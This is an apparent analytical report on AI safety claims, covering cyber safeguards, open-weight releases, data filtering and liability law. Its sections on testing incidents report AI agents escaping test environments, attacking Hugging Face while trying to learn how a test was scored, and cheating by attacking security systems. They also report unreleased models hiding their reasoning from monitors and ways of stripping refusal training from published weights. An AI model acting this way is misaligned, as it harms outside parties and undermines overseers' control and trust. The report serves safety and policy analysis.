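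OpenAI gives users different levels of access to Astra. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses forbidden cyber requests, and accounts that look risky get one that refuses a wider range. A small group of testers can use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first interrupt some legitimate work, including cyber defence.

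The company considered two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm, one of which was misuse by a malicious user. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring have to catch the requests the model does not refuse, and *Path to Astra* gives no figure for all these safeguards combined. It also does not specify how skilled an attacker they should stop, or for how long, so an outsider would find this claim harder to test than Anthropic's "several days".

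The other danger was that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test after a real incident of this kind, so the result is good evidence that Astra avoids this behaviour, but weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has yet seen.

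### Harm without a malicious user

In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face later investigated the attack with an open-weight model. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

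The attack did not involve customer misuse, so identity checks and account bans would have made no difference. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This may well be true, but the claim is about conditions that did not apply in the original test.

The problem is hard to avoid entirely, because developers have to test models without some of their safeguards. The closed test environment then has to prevent most of the harm that those safeguards would prevent in a public product. If the model gets out of that environment, the test can create the danger it was meant to measure.

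Anthropic's models also gained access to real systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the systems belonged to three organisations, and the two that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed. OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet, but Anthropic's models already had a connection because of how the test environment was configured. They had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access.

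IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes sessions involving four models, based on Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing. The sessions lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one, a model gained administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

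If the models believed what they were told, they were making a mistake rather than knowingly defying their developer. Calvin criticises Anthropic for telling Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it does not show that they would have stopped if they had realised the systems were real. A safety claim would need evidence that they would have stopped.

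In June, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raises the estimate to "low" and cites the incidents as a reason for greater uncertainty. The earliest incident happened in April, before Anthropic published the lower estimate.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Companies can also decide not to release a model. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and had no plans to release it. Withholding a model removes the danger from customer use, but staff can still use it, it still runs in test environments, and someone might steal it.

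OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

A second pause followed within a month. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), an internal research model broke through network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now requires training environments for such models to be cut off from the internet, and it assesses safety at several stages of development.

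OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its scope. That better behaviour did not carry over to the next version, so each new version needs its own evidence.

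In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who believed that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Some unreleased models reportedly concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. The companies were discussing whether to keep their strongest models internal or offer them only for certain purposes, such as business use and scientific or mathematical research. Some researchers wanted to stop training new models.

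According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might go slower or show restraint, even at a cost to itself. Business Today adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

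The company's own incidents, which all happened during testing, support the remark. Internal use is also risky because Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. Anthropic warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine this research or introduce weaknesses into later models, and that the company's monitoring does not cover every deployment. Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main policy contains nothing binding about internal use, which would make the framework weakest for the models outsiders know least about.

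### Marketing and motives

Since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, people have suspected AI companies of calling their models too dangerous as a form of advertising. Mythos Preview gave some grounds for the same suspicion. It drew wide attention as a model too risky to release, but an Anthropic representative told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Mythos Preview also cost more than twice as much as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings and hoping for valuations approaching $1 trillion, so a reputation for unmatched power was worth a lot to them.

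Independent tests suggest that the danger was real, even if the company welcomed the publicity. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, and did so better than any publicly available model the institute had tested. The networks were simulated and had no active defenders, so the result does not extend to well-protected companies.

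Warnings about a product can also hurt the company that issues them. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Some of Trump's allies blamed Amodei for the government's closer scrutiny of AI, and in June the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market. Amodei lists the delay to Mythos among several decisions that he says came at a substantial cost to the company. He points out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each, so the decisions alone cannot establish good motives. A restriction can be both justified and profitable, so the evidence of danger is a better basis for judging it than the company's intentions.

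### Favouring large partners

Developers tend to give restricted releases to organisations they already know, so smaller defenders may have to wait even though attackers can target them too. OpenAI made a similar objection when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, at first to about 20 partners, saying that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The objection applies equally when a company chooses who gets access, as with Astra's first testers. OpenAI responds that it will expand access later.

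Anthropic has widened access since April. It now lets organisations apply for vetted access instead of waiting for an invitation. Since September, all Fable users have been able to search source code for weaknesses, and every Claude Enterprise customer has been able to use Mythos through Claude Security. These changes address part of the complaint, but a small charity or a volunteer who maintains free software may still lack an Enterprise subscription or the time for vetting.

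### Deciding whom to trust

Companies also have a conflict of interest when they decide which uses are safe. One of Fable 5's filters restricts work on building advanced AI models, which is mostly work that Anthropic's competitors do. Anthropic says such help might speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, replied in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a company worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that purpose and let everyone else have it.

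At first, Anthropic ran this filter without telling users. After complaints, it changed the filter so that users could see when an older model was answering and developers would receive a reason. The change lets people check how the filter affects them, but it does not resolve Howard's objection, because Anthropic still uses the model for its own research while deciding what its competitors may do with it.

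Governments are not obviously better judges. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The June order shows why he might worry, since it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and imposed a condition the company could not enforce. One critic quoted by Axios compared the situation to sport, where the referee has to be separate from the players. The US government was not fully separate either, since it bought AI systems and was fighting Anthropic in court.

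Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, raised a different problem, that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". This claim is too strong for attacks that need abilities only the best models have, but other attackers can switch to a less safe model.

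## What can be claimed once a model's weights are public?

Most of the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra run on the companies' own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) loses those safeguards, because anyone can then run the model elsewhere. The developer can no longer filter requests, check identities, look for suspicious use or ban accounts. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. It also cannot withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publishing the weights of a dangerously capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

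Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI finds that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, since it did not alter the model and an attacker could.

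Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that further training on ordinary, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Products that use the same model all inherit its flaws, and each product's maker decides whether to install a fix.

A claim that an open-weight model is safe therefore has to cover altered versions. In terms of the earlier definition, the conditions C have to include every version that somebody could make within an assumed budget B:

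expected harm of version v ≤ T, for every v that costs at most B to make

The claim also covers the original model, since using it requires no spending on alterations. B should be the budget of the richest person or group likely to share an altered model, not that of a typical attacker, because once the weights are public, one person can pay for the alteration and give the result to everyone else. When a company keeps the model behind filters, each attacker has to spend time getting past them. The largest models still need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, which, according to the framework, should concentrate the risk among well-resourced attackers. That protection would weaken if somebody offered the altered model as an online service.

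The developer can still make three arguments:

- The model lacks the dangerous ability, even after hostile modification.
- The model adds little to what attackers can already get.
- Society can absorb the misuse.

### Testing altered versions

The first argument, an inability argument, is that the model can't do the harm in question even after someone modifies it. To support this, the developer itself has to build and test a dangerous version of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for such tests because people can tamper with an open-weight model after its release. Developers had often reported only how frequently the released version refused harmful requests.

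Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI made versions of it that almost never refused requests, then trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

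OpenAI compared the altered versions with three other open-weight models and with its own closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level of its Preparedness Framework, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower than o3 on the other three. It answered written questions about biological threats better than human experts, but was worse than them at finding errors in laboratory instructions. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

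In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and further training made little difference. Without hints, every model failed every task in simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This is much better evidence than a refusal rate because the test assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker. But OpenAI was assessing its own product. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from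 its original training data.

Time is a bigger problem for the argument. When the deployment window ends, the developer of an open-weight model can repeat its tests, but it cannot withdraw the copies if the results are bad. Better scaffolding might also overcome some of the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity. The developer would therefore need to show either that no future tools could make the model dangerous, or that the danger would no longer matter by the time such tools existed.

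### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to make an inability argument last longer by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains.

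In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more aggressively and got better results. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered data. The strongest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. Filtering with a second program that rechecked the flagged documents used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

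To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model that always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options together. On that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

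The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of an unwanted subject. Further training on encyclopedia articles, even unrelated ones, soon undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

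However, each training attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. Even at $10 an hour per processor, that would cost $340, about 1/3,000 of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The experiment shows that filtering lasts much longer than earlier methods, but not that it would stop a wealthy attacker. It also tested factual knowledge in fairly small models, not the ability to carry out a project.

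In a separate test of 1,000 questions, giving the filtered models a passage containing the answer restored much of what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking made such passages harder for a model to use, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. That is a good answer when the person needs a single fact, but a weaker one when a capable model can explain a difficult text or combine several.

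Several projects have since tried to make missing knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens and finds that a developer could teach a model the missing material fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters, bringing the resulting model up to an unfiltered model's level took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

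The 20-fold increase does not by itself show whether the model is safe. If restoring the knowledge costs $1,000 after filtering alone, and the cost rises in proportion to the amount of text, suppression would raise the cost to at least $20,000. Someone with the necessary skills might still afford that, and only one person would have to pay, because others could copy the result. The comparison also used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and most people who want medical knowledge have good reasons.

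*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce the loss to honest users. During training, a developer can confine a dual-use ability to a small part of the model, then remove that part before release. It can publish the reduced model and offer the complete one only to people it trusts. The paper also reports that, in tests on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. It is unclear whether such results carry over to models trained on biological sequences. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have already left many viral sequences out of the training data.

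The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that data filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that cost and filtering errors make it difficult to apply to very large datasets. Filtering would probably be harder to use against cyberattacks than against some other dangers, because cyberattacks draw on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

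*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government or company could use the same methods to suppress historical events or unwelcome opinions. Someone who altered public data could also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a reason to publish what a filter removes, at least in general terms, so that outsiders can tell a narrow safety measure from censorship. O'Brien and colleagues complain that companies which mentioned filtering didn't give precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged whether the filtering worked.

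### How fast a comparison dates

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss also used the second argument, that a release adds little to what attackers can already get. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version. OpenAI did not retrain those other models to bring out their full abilities, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. The set of models compared was out of date almost immediately. The SecureBio tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because both appeared after the analysis was complete.

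In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months. It rose to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of any closed model. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their strongest closed models.

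In AISI's July 2026 comparison of cyber abilities, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 figure for cyber abilities, based on GLM-5.3.

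| Assessment | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
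| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ too much for these figures to show a single trend. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber abilities and do not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jump in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's test of building attacks from known weaknesses, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%, although Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only about two months earlier. The Decoder reports that the next leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best US models.

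If open-weight models catch up within months, a developer that compares its model with the competition has to repeat the comparison just before release. The comparison also has to account for the filters on closed models, which may keep most attackers from using those models' abilities. An open-weight model could therefore give these attackers something new even if it is released four months after an equally capable closed model. If rivals later strengthen their filters, attackers will get less from the rivals' models, but the developer of the open-weight model cannot change the copies already in use.

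An old release may add less risk as newer models overtake it. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released eight months later, scores about 152. An attacker who can run Kimi K2.6 has little reason to choose gpt-oss. But small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

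### Whether society can absorb the misuse

The third argument is that other defences will keep the harm below the threshold even though some people will misuse the model. For cyberattacks, this argument relies largely on the lag before abilities similar to those of the best closed models become available without the same safeguards. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can act.

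A few months can make a large difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed model reveals 1,000 serious software weaknesses and that defenders repair half of the remaining ones every two months. If attackers got an open-weight model after four months, 250 weaknesses would remain. If they got it after seven months, about 88 would remain.

Fixing a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Anyone who argues that society can absorb misuse therefore has to consider how quickly people update their software as well as how quickly experts find its flaws.

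Biological threats have no comparable quick fix, and Wallace and colleagues call for wider investment in technologies that make society more resilient to them. Until that resilience exists, a developer would depend on laboratories, hospitals and governments that it does not control. The safety claim would again be conditional, and the developer could do little if the condition failed.

### The case for releasing weights

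Open weights let independent researchers examine a model's internal workings, repeat its developer's tests and study attacks with the same access an attacker would have. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models for this kind of research, and AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending it to the developer. Communities can adapt these models to languages that large companies have neglected.

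Public weights also spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries. A company that depends on a closed model can lose access to it when the provider changes its rules or a government intervenes, as Anthropic's customers found in June. AISI considers it a benefit that nobody can alter or retire an open-weight model once people are using it. This protects honest users, but it also prevents the developer from correcting a mistake.

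Defenders may need this independence most. ORF Middle East argues that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models, and that no list can anticipate who will be attacked next. It says open-weight models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near term for most countries and companies. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack supports this by showing that such models can help investigate an attack, but it doesn't show that they help defenders more than attackers.

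The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that a company can release them later but cannot take them back. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will turn out to have an ability that does 100 units of harm a month, and that its developer discovers this after one month. If the developer can then withdraw the model, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. If copies stay in use for two years, it is 0.05 × 100 × 24 = 120 units. The second figure would be too high if other models would soon have made the same harm possible, but the developer cannot know that in advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* therefore emphasizes what developers do before release.

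According to the framework for open-weight models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it publishes the GLM models. But the framework also states that the general benefits of openness do not decide whether a company should publish a particular model. Under the framework, developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs at lower levels of ability than developers of closed ones, because filters and access controls cannot reduce the risk after release.

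## Who is responsible when a system is used outside its stated conditions?

Developers usually use a licence or terms of use to set out what people may do with a model. Someone who breaks those terms breaches an agreement with the developer, which can close their account. The agreement does not settle who should compensate an injured person, since that person may never have accepted it. In many legal systems, makers are also expected to prepare for some uses they forbid.

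### Expected and unexpected misuse

Product law distinguishes the use a maker intends from the misuse it should expect and the misuse nobody could expect. Here are examples for a kitchen knife and for a chatbot sold as a homework helper:

| | Kitchen knife | Homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Cutting food | Explaining a maths problem |
| Foreseeable misuse | Prising open a tin, which snaps the blade | Asking for medical advice or confiding suicidal thoughts |
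| Unforeseeable misuse | Replacing a blown fuse with the blade | Choosing a dose of medicine by counting the words in an answer |

Foreseeability alone does not make a maker liable. Knife makers can foresee stabbings but aren't normally liable for them, because they can't make a blade that cuts meat but not people. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, pointed out that knives are meant to be sharp and that sharpness alone doesn't make them dangerous products. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, can make it answer a maths question and respond differently to a child who talks about suicide.

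The Michigan case *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc* shows how a court can separate misuse from responsibility. Contrary to his training, Iliades left an industrial press in automatic mode and climbed partly inside to remove parts. The press had a light curtain, a sensor that stops the machine when something blocks its beam. Once Iliades was entirely behind the curtain, the press started again and seriously injured him. Under Michigan law, a manufacturer isn't liable for harm caused by misuse unless that misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Iliades's breach of the rules helps a court decide whether he misused the press. If he did, the court must also decide whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the misuse, which the breach doesn't help to answer.

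US courts limit what a maker has to foresee. One court, quoted in *In Compliance Magazine*, excluded "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". According to the magazine, this is little help to manufacturers, because a jury decides what was foreseeable only after an accident. In *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, Adler and Popper (2019) argue that if people use a product in a reasonably foreseeable way, their claim should not fail because the maker intended a different use.

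### Misuse under the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but that one could reasonably expect, given how people behave and how the system may interact with other technology, including other AI.

The provider sets a system's intended purpose through its terms of use, instructions, technical documents, advertisements and sales statements. A company that advertised its chatbot as a friend for lonely teenagers could hardly claim later that it was intended only for homework help.

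Providers of general-purpose systems can more easily dispute responsibility. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told CEE Legal Matters that such a provider could argue that designing a system for a high-risk use is different from not preventing that use. The argument would fail if the provider's documents mentioned the use.

The Act attaches duties to foreseeable misuse mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Providers have to do the following:

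- Assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, and take measures against them.
- Warn in the instructions about known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger people.
- Design the system so that a human overseer can prevent or reduce these risks.

Teichmann, a legal scholar, adds that the measures must reflect the state of the art. An organisation that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer" in the Act) must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system. If the deployer gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

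The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An ordinary homework chatbot would probably not be high-risk merely because a pupil might confide in it, so these duties would not apply to it even after those dates.

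Separate rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Providers must test these models, including with trial attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 and don't depend on an intended purpose, so a provider cannot avoid them by forbidding cyberattacks in its terms. A voluntary code of practice lists cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess.

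Fines under the Act go to public authorities. A victim who wants compensation has to rely on liability law.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

In the United States, a person injured by a product usually claims that its design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. In California, a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. The consumer-expectation test requires a product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A design fails the risk-benefit test if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which depends largely on whether a safer design was practical.

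Suppose a developer could make its chatbot end conversations in which a user repeatedly mentions self-harm and direct the user to a person instead. In this example, with invented numbers, the change would each year cost $5 million, including the loss to people who found those conversations helpful, and prevent 10 serious injuries that a court values at $2 million each. The benefit would be $20 million, so leaving the change out would look like a defect. If the change prevented only two injuries, the benefit would be $4 million and the developer could defend leaving it out.

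A warning must cover dangers that the maker knew or should have known about. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't obviously warn parents that it might encourage a child's delusions. A warning also doesn't generally excuse a dangerous design that the maker could have fixed at reasonable cost. Warnings are even less effective against deliberate misuse, because the person reading them wants to cause harm.

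US courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled that product liability did not cover the contents of a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms. AI developers can argue that a chatbot's answers are information, like the contents of the guide. Plaintiffs can reply that they are challenging how the software behaves, such as its failure to end a dangerous conversation, and that a book has no comparable behavior. If plaintiffs lose that argument, they can still sue for negligence, which does not require a product.

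### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product in EU countries. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows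 that it is likely. The developer can rebut that presumption.

Several provisions limit what a developer can gain by pointing to a user's misuse:

- A contract cannot exclude or limit the developer's liability to the injured person.
- If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce the developer's liability.
- If the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it.

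A stranger injured by a criminal who used a defective chatbot could claim full compensation from its developer, while a user injured through their own misuse might receive less. Both would first have to show that the chatbot was defective.

The directive also keeps a developer liable for defects caused by missing safety updates for as long as it can still update its software. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the developer's control and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. This could include a company that retrains an open-weight model and sells access to it. The original developer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Publishing a finding about a weakness would make that defence harder to use for every developer whose model has the same weakness.

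Many AI harms remain outside the directive. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the July attack. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used purely for work. A fraud victim who lost only money would probably need another legal basis. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

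### The misuse defence in *Raine*

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known test of the misuse defence in a chatbot case. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed it in California in August 2025 after his death by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, discussed suicide methods with him and encouraged him. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems allegedly identified 377 of his messages as self-harm content, and the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

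OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its filing, the company argues that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event, Raine's misuse caused or contributed to the harm (quoted in Futurism). Misuse is therefore a fallback argument in case the court finds some cause. *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* (Thubron) reports that the company listed "unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the causes. OpenAI noted that its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on answers as their only source of truth. It also cited earlier suicidal thoughts and unanswered requests for help that Raine had described to the chatbot. The conversation records are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

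The ban on self-harm requests supports the claim that the use was unauthorised but weakens the claim that it was unforeseeable, because OpenAI must have expected such requests in order to forbid them. The term about relying on answers is less relevant because it deals with factual errors, whereas the parents complain that the chatbot encouraged their son. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

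The courts have so far ruled on procedure. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped *Raine* with similar cases in February, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the 12 cases were to wait until a trial judge took over. In early 2026, a survey by lawyers on Mondaq found that the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Raine a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence since.

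### Other cases

An earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, got slightly further. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, but the parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were true. According to Mondaq, the case also left open whether the chatbot was a product.

In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had objected that the mother's estate was already suing in state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge answered that whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm is not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged harm to others. This ruling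 was also procedural, but the distinction matters for the misuse defence because Soelberg's mother had not misused the chatbot.

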